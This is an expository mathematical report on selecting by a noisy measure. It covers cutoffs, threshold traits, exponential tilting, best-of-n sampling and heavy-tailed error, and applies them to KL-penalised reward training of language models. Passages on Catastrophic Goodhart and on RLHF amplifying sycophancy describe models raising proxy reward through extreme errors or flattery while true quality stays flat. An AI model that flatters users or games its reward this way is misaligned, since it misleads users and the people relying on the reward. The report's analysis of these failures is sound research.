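
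### When is measurement error harmless?

The condition can hold even if m(x) rises and then falls. *When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulates an industry of 50 firms, each with high skill (1) or low skill (0). A firm's performance is its skill plus its luck, which is random but never changes. Each period, newcomers, half of them highly skilled, replace the worst-performing 10% of firms. When luck follows a normal distribution, the share of highly skilled firms keeps rising for 100 periods. When luck follows a distribution in which extreme values are much more common, the share rises at first but later falls back to about 50%, where it started. In that case, an observer looking for good practices to copy would do better to study firms that had survived 20 periods than firms that had survived 100.

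Even so, a cutoff on performance can't lower average skill in this model. Skilled and unskilled firms draw their luck from the same distribution, so a skilled firm is always at least as likely to clear a given cutoff. The same argument works whenever X is Y plus an error that is independent of Y. A higher Y then never reduces the chance of clearing the cutoff, so selecting on X affects average Y in the same way as an increasing rule applied to Y itself. The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* sets this result as an exercise and concludes that choosing by such a measure is never worse than choosing at random.

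Its next exercise shows that when an evaluator's errors aren't independent of true worth, the evaluator can be right on average about every kind of proposal and still lead us to choose badly. Suppose half of all proposals are worth 1 and always get a rating of 1. The other half are worthless, but the evaluator is unsure about them and rates each one −3 or 3 with equal chance. The ratings of the worthless proposals correctly average 0, and ratings across all proposals have a correlation of 0.23 with true worth. But every proposal rated 3 is worthless, so keeping the top quarter lowers the average worth from 0.5 to 0.

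If an evaluator is unbiased, the covariance between rating and worth equals the variance of worth, so the correlation is positive unless all proposals are equally good. A positive correlation therefore cannot rule out this failure, which becomes likely when the worst proposals are also the hardest to judge. Denrell and Liu (2012) argue in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* that the most successful people need not have the highest expected ability.

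### Stronger guarantees

Few people who select on X have enough data to check every cutoff, so they usually rely on a stronger assumption that is easier to defend from what they know about X and Y. Each condition in the table implies all those above it.

| Condition | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| Positive correlation | Average Y rises if the weight rises with X in a straight line |
| Positive expectation dependence | No increasing rule lowers average Y |
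| m(x) never decreases | In addition, a stricter cutoff never gives a lower average Y than a more lenient one |
| The share of individuals with Y above y, among those with X = x, never decreases with x, for any level y | In addition, no increasing rule lowers the share of individuals above any level of Y |
| Monotone likelihood ratio | The same, whatever the mix of Y in the original population |

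If the regression function m(x) never decreases, expectation dependence holds, because everyone above the cutoff has an m(x) at least as high as everyone below it.

The *monotone likelihood ratio property* compares how likely each value x of X is under a higher and a lower value of Y. It holds if, for every such pair of Y values, the likelihood under the higher value divided by the likelihood under the lower one never decreases as x increases. Higher values of X are then always at least as good evidence of high Y as lower values are. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, shows how this property implies weaker ones.

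In the simulated industry with normal luck (standard deviation 1), the ratio for a firm with performance x is exp(x − ½), which rises without limit. With the other distribution, the ratio rises to about 2.6 at a performance of 1.6 and then declines towards 1. If half of all firms are highly skilled, the chance that a firm is one of them falls from 72% at a performance of 1.6 to 55% at a performance of 10.

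If m(x) rises with x, selecting for high X won't lower the average of Y, but it can make individuals with the highest Y rarer. Egozcue and colleagues construct examples by mixing individuals whose ranks on X and Y agree perfectly with individuals whose ranks are exactly reversed. Suppose X and Y are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ranks agree for three quarters of individuals and are reversed for the rest. Then m(x) = 0.25 + 0.5x, a rising straight line. Discarding the 5% of individuals with the lowest X raises average Y from 0.5 to about 0.51. But it also removes a quarter of the individuals with Y above 0.95, so their share of the population falls from 5% to 3.9%.

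X and Y have *positive quadrant dependence* when no cutoff on X lowers the share of individuals above any level of Y. This property implies expectation dependence, and Egozcue and colleagues built their examples to prove that the converse is false. The difference is important if the hidden attribute is harmful only at extreme levels.

### Cutoffs on a normal distribution

These complications disappear when X and Y are *jointly normal*. If we measure both in standard deviations from their averages, joint normality means that

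Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) · Z,

where ρ is the correlation and Z is normally distributed noise, independent of X. Selecting on X does not change the average of Z, so m(x) = ρx, and any rule moves average Y by ρ times as much as it moves average X. A positive correlation is then enough for all the guarantees in the table, as Liang notes. In the original units of Y, with σ_Y for its standard deviation and i for the selection intensity,

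shift in Y = ρ · σ_Y · i.

Two variables can each be normal without being jointly normal. If X is normal and Y equals X for three quarters of individuals and −X for the rest, then Y is also normal, but X and Y are not jointly normal. Here too, mild selection on X can make extreme values of Y rarer.

*Truncation selection* keeps everyone above a cutoff t and nobody below it. The height of the normal curve at x is φ(x) = exp(−x²/2) / √(2π), and its slope is −x · φ(x). Adding up x · φ(x) from t upwards therefore gives φ(t). To get the average X of the selected group, we divide by the share q that is above the cutoff:

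i = φ(t) / q.

| Share kept, q | Cutoff, t | Selection intensity, i | Shift in Y if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.76 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 3.37 | 1.68 |

Stricter cutoffs bring diminishing returns. A breeder who keeps one animal in ten instead of one in two raises selection intensity by 0.96 standard deviations. Keeping one in a hundred adds another 0.91 but requires measuring ten times as many animals for each one kept. Another tenfold increase adds only 0.70. This happens because the normal curve falls so steeply that most individuals above a high cutoff are only just above it. Those in the top 1% have an average X of 2.67 standard deviations, not far above the cutoff of 2.33.

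### Traits that appear at a threshold

Many hidden attributes are all-or-nothing, such as whether an animal develops a disease, although many small genetic and environmental influences may add up to the result. The geneticist Sewell Wright studied the number of toes in guinea pigs and supposed, in 1934, that this visible trait depends on an unseen continuous quantity. Dempster and Lerner (1950) developed the theory for breeding in *Heritability of Threshold Characters*, which has an appendix by Alan Robertson.

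Falconer (1965), in *The inheritance of liability to certain diseases*, applied the idea to human medicine. *Liability* combines a person's inherited tendency with all the external circumstances that make the disease more or less likely. A person has the disease if and only if their liability exceeds a threshold. Falconer chose a scale on which liability is normally distributed, which excludes diseases caused by a single major gene.

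Suppose 1% of a population has a trait whose liability is jointly normal with X, with a correlation of 0.5, and we keep the top 10% on X. The liability threshold for the trait is then 2.33 standard deviations above the population mean. The people we keep average 1.76 standard deviations above the mean on X, so selection raises average liability by 0.5 × 1.76 = 0.88 standard deviations.

Selection also narrows the spread of liability. It reduces the variance of X from 1 to i(t − i) + 1 = 0.17, so the variance of liability falls to ρ² × 0.17 + (1 − ρ²) = 0.79, and its standard deviation to 0.89. The threshold is now (2.33 − 0.88) / 0.89 = 1.63 standard deviations above the selected group's average. If we treat the group's liability as normal, about 5.2% of the group lies beyond the threshold. An exact calculation also gives 5.2%, so the trait has become about five times as common.

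Falconer's own method assumes that two groups have the same variance of liability, because otherwise they have no common scale. Here that assumption would give 7.4%, which is too high because one group has a narrower spread of liability.

The share rises fivefold because individuals with the trait are about five times as likely to clear the cutoff as the population as a whole. Their average liability is 2.67 standard deviations, the selection intensity for the top 1%. Their average X is half of that, 1.33, just above the cutoff of 1.28. So 52% of them clear the cutoff, compared with 10% of the whole population. The trait's share among those selected is therefore 1% × 52 / 10, or 5.2%.

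The rarer the trait, the more extreme the liability of the people who have it, and the larger the share of them who clear the cutoff. In the next table, the correlation stays at 0.5 and the selected share at 10%, so average liability rises by 0.88 standard deviations in every row.

| Share with the trait before | Threshold, in standard deviations | Share with the trait after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
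| 50% | 0 | 84% | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 1.28 | 32% | 3.2 times |
| 1% | 2.33 | 5.2% | 5.2 times |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.68% | 6.8 times |

A rare trait can become several times as common while average liability moves by less than one standard deviation, because few individuals lie beyond a distant threshold and many more lie just short of it. In Falconer's example, a disease affects 5% of a population whose average liability is 1.6 standard deviations below the threshold, and 20% of one whose average is 0.8 below. When we keep a tenth of the population, no trait can become more than ten times as common, since the selected group can't contain more carriers than the whole population did. A trait that has multiplied may still be rare. In the last row of the table, 99.3% of the selected individuals don't have it.

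Stricter selection brings diminishing returns for average liability, but not necessarily for the trait's frequency. If we keep the top 1% on X instead of the top 10%, average liability rises by 1.33 standard deviations instead of 0.88, an increase about 50% larger. But the trait, which began at 1%, now appears in about 13% of the selected group, two and a half times its frequency when we keep the top 10%. With a correlation of −0.5, selecting the top 10% would almost eliminate the trait, leaving it in about one individual in 7,000.

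Threshold traits are also easy to overlook in data, because recording only whether each individual has the trait makes the correlation with X look weaker. If K is the share of individuals with the trait and z is the height of the normal curve at the threshold, then

correlation of X with the trait = ρ · z / √(K(1 − K)).

For a trait present in 1% of the population, a correlation of 0.5 with liability becomes a correlation of 0.13 with the trait itself. Using 0.13 in the straight-line rule gives a forecast that selecting the top 10% on X raises the trait's share from 1% to 3.3%, well below the correct 5.2%. The forecast is too low because the chance of having the trait rises more and more steeply with X over most of the range.

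Breeders use the squared form of this formula to convert *heritability*, the share of a trait's variance that comes from the summed effects of individual genes, between the visible scale and liability. *Comparison of linear and threshold models for genetic evaluation of morphological defects*, a study of Nellore cattle, puts the heritability of depigmentation at 0.54 for liability but only 0.12 for the visible defect. The conversion depends on how common the trait is. In simulations of pig breeding, *Genotyping both live and dead animals to improve post-weaning survival of pigs* sets the heritability of survival at 0.02 on the visible scale, which corresponds to about 0.03 for liability if half the pigs survive and about 0.09 if 95% do.

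## What happens when selection is gradual instead of all-or-nothing?

A cutoff can separate two animals that differ by a gram. Much selection is less abrupt. If one strain of bacteria divides slightly faster than another, it slowly comes to outnumber it, and at no single moment does the slower strain disappear. The standard model of such selection is *exponential tilting*, which multiplies each individual's share of the population by exp(βX) and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1:

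new share = old share · exp(βX) / Z(β), where Z(β) = E[exp(βX)].

The Swedish actuary Fredrik Esscher introduced this reweighting in 1932 in work on insurance risk. The number β sets the strength of selection. At β = 0 nothing changes, and at β = ln 2, about 0.69, each extra unit of X doubles an individual's weight. The *normalising constant* Z(β) is the same for everyone and keeps the average weight at 1. It has to be finite, which rules out some heavy-tailed populations.

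A tilt of strength β never reduces anyone's weight to zero, so a second tilt of strength −β restores the original population. Reweighting can't undo a cull of every animal below a cutoff, because the culled animals have zero weight.

### The covariance changes as selection proceeds

Write E_β[ ] for an average over the tilted population. The average of Y is then

E_β[Y] = E[Y · exp(βX)] / E[exp(βX)].

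To see how this changes as β increases, differentiate it. Differentiating exp(βX) with respect to β brings down a factor of X, so the quotient rule gives

rate of change of E_β[Y] = E_β[XY] − E_β[X] · E_β[Y] = Cov_β(X, Y).

The average of Y changes at a rate equal to the covariance of X and Y in the already tilted population. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves this formula in an analysis of language models that learn to flatter their users.

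If we replace Y with X, the rate becomes the variance of X, which is never negative, so stronger tilting never lowers average X. Dividing the rate for Y by the rate for X gives the change in average Y per unit of change in average X. This ratio, Cov_β(X, Y) / Var_β(X), is the regression slope in the tilted population. The straight-line rule is therefore correct for each small step of selection, provided we re-estimate the slope at each step.

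When selection is weak, the shift in average Y is about β · Cov(X, Y), where Cov(X, Y) is the starting covariance. If that covariance is positive, average Y rises for every β up to some limit. The limit may be small, as in the seedling example, where short, medium and tall plants bear 0, 3 and 1 fruits.

| β | Short | Medium | Tall | Average height | Average fruit | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
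| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 24% | 32% | 44% | 1.20 | 1.41 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 16% | 30% | 54% | 1.38 | 1.43 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 9% | 24% | 67% | 1.58 | 1.40 | −0.14 |
| ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 5% | 19% | 76% | 1.71 | 1.33 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 0% | 5% | 95% | 1.95 | 1.09 | −0.09 |

At first, tall plants mostly replace short ones, which bear no fruit. By β = 0.6 few short plants remain, and after that tall plants mainly replace medium ones, which bear more fruit than tall ones do. At β = ln 4 the three heights have weights in the ratio 1 : 4 : 16, so average fruit is (4 × 3 + 16 × 1) / 21, the same 1.33 the grower started with. As β grows further, the average approaches 1, the yield of a tall plant.

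A forecast from the starting covariance adds β/3 to the original 1.33. At β = 0.1 the forecast is 1.367, close to the true figure of 1.364, but at β = 1 it is 1.67 and the true figure is 1.40. If m(x) never decreased, the covariance could not become negative at any β, so the forecast would at least have the right direction.

The original population does contain some warning of the reversal. The covariance itself changes at the rate

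E_β[(X − average X)² · (Y − average Y)],

which is negative when individuals with unusual X, high or low, tend to have less Y than average. For the untilted seedlings it is −5/9. At that rate the covariance would fall from 1/3 to zero at β = 0.6, and this is indeed where average fruit peaks. The agreement is lucky, though. The same extrapolation gives an average of 0.89 fruits at β = 2, and the true average there is 1.22.

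Two populations can start with the same covariance and still end up with very different averages. Suppose a second grower's plants bear 0.83, 1.33 and 1.83 fruits at the three heights. Both growers start with the same average height, average fruit and covariance, but strong selection lowers the first grower's average fruit to 1 and raises the second's to 1.83. Karev notes in *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* that the distant future is still easy to predict, because only the individuals with the highest growth rate will be left.

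Soubki and colleagues simulated training on a set of answers small enough to list completely. When they recalculated the covariance at each step, the results added up exactly to the total change in a trait.

### Tilting a normal distribution

Suppose X is normal and we measure it in standard deviations from its average. Tilting multiplies the height of the curve, which is proportional to exp(−x²/2), by exp(βx). Completing the square gives

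exp(−x²/2) · exp(βx) = exp(β²/2) · exp(−(x − β)²/2).

The first factor on the right is a constant, so normalising cancels it. This leaves the original bell curve shifted right by β, with the same spread.

If X and Y are jointly normal, average Y moves ρ times as far as average X, so it rises by ρβ standard deviations. In the original units,

shift in Y = β · Cov(X, Y).

Both variances, the correlation and the covariance stay the same, so in this case the starting covariance gives the right forecast at any strength of selection.

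A cutoff with the same effect on the averages reduces variation in the population and weakens the correlation. Keeping only the top 10%, for example, lowers a correlation of 0.5 to 0.23. A breeder selecting again among the survivors would have less variation to work with, whereas a second tilt of the same strength would move both averages as far as the first did.

The difference in spread matters for traits that appear at a threshold. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, a cutoff at the top 10% raised a trait's share from 1% to 5.2%. A tilt that moves average liability equally far raises it to 7.4%, which matches Falconer's figure because his assumption of equal variances is correct under tilting. For a trait that begins at 0.1%, the tilt gives about 1.3%, almost twice the share under the cutoff. A tilt can also multiply a trait's share by any factor, up to the point where everyone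 has the trait, because its weights grow without limit as X increases.

Those unlimited weights become a problem in a finite population. Among 1,000 individuals from a normal distribution, the highest X is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average, so a tilt can hardly raise average X by 3. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) measures how unequal the weights have become as 1 divided by the average of w², which is exp(−β²) for a normal population under tilting. At β = 1 the 1,000 individuals carry as much information as 368 equally weighted ones, and at β = 2 as much as 18. At β = 3 they carry less than one individual's worth, so the bell-curve formula no longer predicts what happens in the actual population.

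### Growth at different rates

Tilting happens when types multiply at constant but unequal rates. In *replicator dynamics*, a model biologists use for genes, strains and species, each type's share grows at that type's growth rate minus the population's average growth rate. If a type's growth rate is gX, its numbers multiply by exp(gtX) over time t. This tilts the shares with β = gt.

The strengths of successive rounds of selection add, because exp(β₁X) · exp(β₂X) = exp((β₁ + β₂)X). A spring with β = 0.2 and a summer with β = 0.5, in either order, have the same effect as a single round with β = 0.7. Karev (2009), in *Replicator equations and the principle of minimal production of information*, proves more generally that when growth rates vary over time, the outcome depends on the total growth each type has accumulated.

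Selection in separate rounds works the same way. If each round weights an individual in proportion to w, its weight after t rounds is proportional to wᵗ. In the earlier example, the four individuals had X values of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each round weighted them in proportion to X. After four rounds their weights are in the ratio 1 : 16 : 81 : 256, and average Y is 4.58, matching the round-by-round calculation. Since X⁴ = exp(4 ln X), four rounds are equivalent to a tilt of strength 4 on the logarithm of X.

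### The smallest change that achieves a given average

Many reweightings of a population produce the same average X. Tilting is the one that disturbs the population least, if we measure disturbance by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For an original distribution p and a new one q, this is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) · ln(q(x) / p(x)).

The ratio q(x) / p(x) is the weight w, so the divergence is the average logarithm of the weight over the new population. It is zero if nothing has changed and positive otherwise. When a breeder keeps the top 10%, every surviving animal has a weight of 10, so the divergence is ln 10, or 2.30. The divergence isn't a true distance, because swapping p and q generally gives a different number. For the breeder's herd, swapping them gives infinity, because 90% of the original animals are absent from the new herd.

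To prove that tilting is best, write p_β for the tilted population and let q be any other reweighting with the same average X. Substituting the formula for p_β into the definition gives

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p_β) + β · E_q[X] − ln Z(β),

where E_q[X] is the average of X under q. The last two terms are the same for every q with the required average. The only part we can reduce is KL(q ‖ p_β), and it reaches its minimum of zero when q is the tilt itself.

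In a normal population, the divergence of a tilt is β²/2. A tilt that raises average X by 1.76 standard deviations therefore has a divergence of 1.54, compared with 2.30 for a cutoff at the top 10%, which raises the average by the same amount. Statisticians had long recommended choosing the distribution with the least divergence as a principle of cautious inference. Karev points out that this principle doesn't have to be assumed for replicator dynamics, because a growing population satisfies it at every moment.

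### Training with a penalty for change

Developers often fine-tune language models by *reinforcement learning*, which makes answers with a high reward more probable. Here the population consists of all the answers the model might give to a prompt, an answer's share is its probability, and the reward is X. To stop the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour, developers commonly subtract a penalty proportional to the divergence, so that training aims to maximise

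E_q[X] − KL(q ‖ p) / β.

By the identity above, this equals (ln Z(β) − KL(q ‖ p_β)) / β, which is largest when q = p_β. The ideal result of training is therefore a tilt. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives essentially this proof and adds that any other distribution falls short of the maximum by KL(q ‖ p_β) / β.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the original model as a prior belief and the exponential of the reward as evidence, which makes the tilted model the updated belief. (The paper's β is the weight on the KL penalty, so it corresponds to 1/β in this report.) Without the penalty, the best policy would give only the highest-scoring answer, no matter how well the reward measured quality. A tilt approaches this limit as β goes to infinity. Frank draws the same parallel for natural selection, with relative fitness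 as the evidence.

Korbak and colleagues also mention that reward rose during training roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence, which their account did not yet explain. The normal case suggests a reason. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a tilt with divergence K raises the average by exactly σ√(2K). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that when true quality is normally distributed, no method of choosing answers at divergence K can raise average quality by more than σ√(2K). With a divergence of 2, for example, the gain is at most two standard deviations.

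Forecasting a hidden attribute is harder when a real network is involved, because the network may be unable to represent the ideal tilt. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, among the distributions q the network can represent, the best under the penalised objective is the one with the smallest KL(q ‖ p_β). That distribution may give different weights to answers with equal rewards, in which case the weight no longer depends on X alone and m(x) can change.

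The other complication is that training tilts the answers to each prompt separately and cannot change which prompts people send. Suppose programming questions get long answers with high rewards and greetings get short answers with low rewards, but length and reward are unrelated among answers to the same prompt. Length and reward are then positively correlated across all answers, yet the ideal tilt leaves average length unchanged. The relevant covariance is the within-prompt covariance, averaged over prompts. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* notes that a single tilt over the pooled answers is equivalent only if the normalising constant is the same for every prompt.

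### Picking the best of n

To find the weights that best-of-n sampling gives, let F(x) be the share of the original population scoring at or below x. If there are no ties, an answer with score x wins when all the other n − 1 draws score lower, which has probability F(x)ⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n draws could be the winner, so the weight is

w(x) = n · F(x)ⁿ⁻¹.

With ties, as among the seedlings, the share of winners at x is F(x)ⁿ minus the same power of the share strictly below x.

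In best-of-n selection, an individual's weight never exceeds n. For n = 10, the weight is 0.02 for the median individual, 3.9 at the 90th percentile and almost 10 at the very top. A cutoff that keeps the top tenth gives everyone below it a weight of 0 and everyone above it a weight of 10. Best-of-ten is similar, but its weights rise gradually.

Keeping the highest scorer of n random draws is also a tilt, but on the logarithm of an individual's percentile rank, F(x), instead of on X. The weight equals n · exp((n − 1) · ln F(x)), so the tilt has strength n − 1. It would be a tilt on X itself only if ln F(x) were linear in x. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that, for scores without ties, this happens in just one family of distributions, in which F rises exponentially up to a maximum score. The normal distribution is not in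 that family. The next table compares three rules that each raise the average of a normal X by 1.54 standard deviations.

| | Cutoff at the top 15.5% | Best of 10 | Tilt with β = 1.54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at the average X | 0 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| Weight 3 standard deviations above it | 6.5 | 9.9 | 31 |
| Variance of X afterwards | 0.20 | 0.34 | 1 |
| Divergence from the original | 1.87 | 1.40 | 1.18 |

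Best-of-ten is closer to the tilt in divergence but closer to the cutoff in variance. If Y is jointly normal with X, all three rules move Y's average equally far, but the tilt leaves more individuals at the extremes.

When m(x) is curved, selection methods that produce the same average height can differ even in the average of the unmeasured attribute. If the seedling grower draws two plants and keeps the taller, the average height is 1.44. Tilting could give the same average, and so could discarding twelve of every thirteen short plants and keeping all the rest.

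| Rule | Short | Medium | Tall | Average fruit | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard 12 of 13 short plants | 4% | 48% | 48% | 1.93 | 0.27 |
| Best of 2 | 11% | 33% | 56% | 1.56 | 0.16 |
| Tilt with β = 0.72 | 14% | 28% | 58% | 1.43 | 0.15 |

The tilt changes the population least for a given average X, but it also produces the least fruit. A tilt yields at most 1.43 fruits, whatever its strength, and best-of-two yields more. Minimizing divergence for a given average X therefore doesn't guarantee a good outcome for Y.

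People often quote ln n − (n − 1)/n as the divergence of best-of-n. The formula is exact when no scores tie and is otherwise an upper bound, as *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes. For n = 2, the formula gives 0.19, but the seedlings' true divergence is 0.16.

The strongest result on how close best-of-n comes to tilting concerns very long answers. Balasundaram and Rameshwar assume that each token (a piece of text) depends on a limited stretch of what came before, and that the reward is a sum of local contributions. Under these assumptions, the divergence per token between the two methods shrinks to zero as the answer gets longer, though the total divergence need not. But n has to grow exponentially with length. At a divergence of 0.1 per token, an answer of 100 tokens would need about 22,000 draws.

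For a modest fixed n, best-of-n is not guaranteed to perform about as well as a tilt. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three possible answers, which have probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-n gets noticeably less reward than a tilt with the same divergence from the original distribution until n reaches about 50. The paper's *soft* version fixes this by drawing n answers and choosing one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(βX), where X is the score. As n increases, this method approaches the tilt, and its divergence from the tilt falls in proportion to 1/n. Stronger tilts, which have larger β, need more draws. For scores between 0 and 1, the paper's bound guarantees a divergence below 0.1 with 3 draws at β = 1, 367 at β = 5 and about 55,000 at β = 10.

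Khalaf and colleagues still always pick the highest score but make n random, drawing it from a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of chance events) and adding one. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the divergence of this method exceeds that of a tilt with the same average score by at most 0.007. Replacing any continuous score with its rank spreads it evenly, but a tilt on rank differs from a tilt on the raw score because ranks stop at 1, so an exceptional score gets hardly more weight than a very good one.

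In practice, best-of-n and tilting can still give similar results. Aouad and colleagues used small reward models to score 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, with a much larger model supplying the "true" quality. They applied both methods to the same answers and measured how the best achievable quality depended on the amount of data used to train the scorer. One formula, linear in the square root of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, fitted both methods almost equally well. With the smallest scorer, it explained 99.2% of the variation for best-of-n and 99.1% for tilting, and the two figures differed by at most one percentage point in all five settings tested. These results concern average quality with each method at its best setting, before n or β is large enough to do harm. They don't show that the methods select the same answers or would shift some other attribute equally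 far.

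## Why can very strong selection leave the hidden attribute where it began?

Many measurements consist of the thing someone wants plus an error:

X = Y + ε.

An exam mark, for example, combines what a pupil knows with luck on the day. We assume for now that the error ε is independent of Y. Whether stricter and stricter selection on X keeps raising Y then depends on how common extreme values of Y and ε are, which can't be determined from their variances and correlations.

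### Regression to the mean

Suppose Y and ε are both normal with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. An independent error adds nothing to the covariance of X and Y, which is therefore just the variance of Y, or 1. The variance of X is 1 + 1 = 2. The regression slope is 1/2, and because X and Y are jointly normal, m(x) is exactly x/2. With other averages and variances,

m(x) = E[Y] + (x − E[X]) · Var(Y) / (Var(Y) + Var(ε)).

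This is *regression to the mean*, named for what happens when someone measures the selected individuals again. Pupils who scored 6 have an average Y of 3, and their new errors average zero, so their second scores also average 3. Selection on X is only half as effective as selection on Y would be, but that proportion stays the same however extreme the scores are.

Extreme scores still reflect Y as well as error, because very large values of a normal variable are so rare. The density of a combination of Y and ε is proportional to exp(−(Y² + ε²)/2), so a score of 6 made up of 3 units of each is e⁹, or about 8,100, times as common as one made up of no Y and 6 units of error.

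### When the error has a heavy tail

Suppose the error instead has the density 2 / (π(1 + ε²)²), a rescaled Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Its average is still 0 and its variance is still 1, so the correlation between X and Y is still 0.71. But the share of errors above a high level s is now about 0.21/s³. Doubling s makes such errors only eight times rarer, whereas under any exponential decay, doubling a large enough s would make them rarer by a far larger factor. A score of 6 made up entirely of error is now 6.6 times as common as one split evenly between the attribute and error.

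The average Y above a cutoff follows from the calculation used earlier for truncation selection. An individual with error ε clears the cutoff t if Y exceeds t − ε. Adding up y · φ(y) from t − ε upwards gives φ(t − ε), and averaging this over all errors gives the density of X at t, written f(t). So if Y is normal with variance 1,

E[Y | X > t] = f(t) / P(X > t).

| Cutoff, t | Average Y above it, normal error | Average Y above it, heavy-tailed error | Share above it, heavy-tailed error |
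|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.06 | 21% |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.37 | 6.3% |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.33 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 2.21 | 0.99 | 0.49% |
| 5 | 2.68 | 0.71 | 0.21% |
| 10 | 5.10 | 0.31 | 0.022% |

Mild selection raises average Y slightly more with the heavy-tailed error, because most of the error's values are small and a few huge ones account for much of its variance. Average Y falls once the cutoff passes about 2.5. For a high cutoff t, it is roughly 3/t, which approaches the original average of zero. Individuals who score above 10 have an average X of 14.9, and only 0.3 of that is Y. Average Y never falls below zero, since selecting on Y plus an independent error can't be worse than choosing at random.

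Exchanging the two distributions reverses the result. If Y has the heavy tail and the error is normal, the same calculation now gives the average *error* above each cutoff. Individuals above 10 have an average Y of 14.6 and an average error of 0.3, so strict selection works very well. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, mention share trading as a case where returns are heavy-tailed. Capping a trading agent's reward would protect against extreme errors, but it would also remove the agent's incentive to pursue huge gains and avoid huge losses.

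If Y and the error ε have the same heavy-tailed distribution, each makes up half of a high score on average, by symmetry. But *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that hardly any individual is close to that average. Almost every extreme score is either nearly all Y or nearly all ε, with equal probability.

The Laplace distribution, whose tails decay exponentially, falls between the normal and heavy-tailed cases. Suppose half of a model's answers are right (Y = 1) and half are wrong (Y = 0). As with the skilled and unskilled firms earlier, nearly all extreme scorers are right if the error is normal, but only about half are if it has a heavy tail. To score x, a wrong answer needs an error of x, while a right one needs only x − 1. If the error follows a Laplace distribution with scale 1, the smaller error is e times as likely at every high score, so the share of right answers levels off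 at e/(1 + e), or 73%. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that these three outcomes hold for any Y with an upper limit.

### The theorems on heavy-tailed error

Kwa and colleagues prove results both for cutoffs and for training language models with a divergence penalty.

| Selection | Tail of the error | Other assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting with little divergence | Heavy enough to give X a heavy tail | X has a finite average and Y is light-tailed | Average X can be as high as one likes while average Y hardly moves |
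| Ideal training under a divergence penalty | Light | Y is light-tailed, has no upper limit and is independent of the error | Average Y rises without limit as the penalty weakens |
| Cutoff | Heavy | Y is independent of the error and has a much lighter tail | Average Y returns to where it began |
| Cutoff | Lighter than any exponential | Y has a finite average and no upper limit, and is independent of the error | Average Y rises without limit |

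The cutoff theorem for heavy-tailed error requires the error to be *subexponential*, meaning that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, it is almost always because one of them is very large. "Much lighter" means that the tail of Y is negligible compared with the tail of the error, even when multiplied by t raised to some power greater than 1.

The heavy-tailed example shows how the first result works. About 2 individuals in 10 billion score above 1,000. Suppose we reweight the population so that one in 1,000 does. These individuals average about 1,500, so average X rises by 1.5. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original population is only 0.014, whereas with normal error the same rise would require a divergence of at least 0.56. If we instead reweight the population so that one in 10,000 scores above a million, average X rises by 150, the divergence is 0.003, and average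 Y rises by less than a billionth.

In general, raising the share of cases with X above t to c/t adds at least about c to average X. The divergence is roughly (c/t) · ln(1/P(X > t)). In a heavy-tailed distribution, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. Language models can in principle reweight their outputs this way, because they build an answer one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text.

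This theorem is about which policies exist, not whether training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty, reward and divergence will more likely both become large, in which case Y could still rise. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence near a fixed target, because once average reward is large, making the errors more extreme raises it more than improving the answers does.

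### Why no tilt exists

The ideal result of penalised training is a tilt, which weights each answer in proportion to exp(βX). If Y and ε are independent, this weight splits into two factors:

exp(βX) = exp(βY) · exp(βε), so Z(β) = E[exp(βY)] · E[exp(βε)].

The tilt therefore changes the distribution of Y exactly as selecting on Y itself with the same β would. It also tilts the error, which adds divergence without affecting Y. A weaker penalty means a larger β and therefore a higher average Y.

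All this requires the normalising constant Z(β) to be finite. If the error has a heavy upper tail, exp(βε) grows faster than the tail shrinks, however small β is, so Z(β) is infinite and the tilted distribution does not exist. The training objective then has no maximum, because for any distribution there is another that scores higher. If the error is Laplace with scale b, the tilted distribution exists only when β is below 1/b.

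A real language model can produce only finitely many answers because their length is limited, so its rewards are bounded and a tilt always exists. But if a few answers have enormous errors, even a small β gives them nearly all the weight. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

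They also tested the theory by simulating best-of-n with artificial errors and n up to 65,536. Average Y kept rising when the errors were normally distributed. With lognormal and Student's t errors, it started to fall when n was between 100 and 1,000 in five of six cases. With errors from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, it never rose much above zero.

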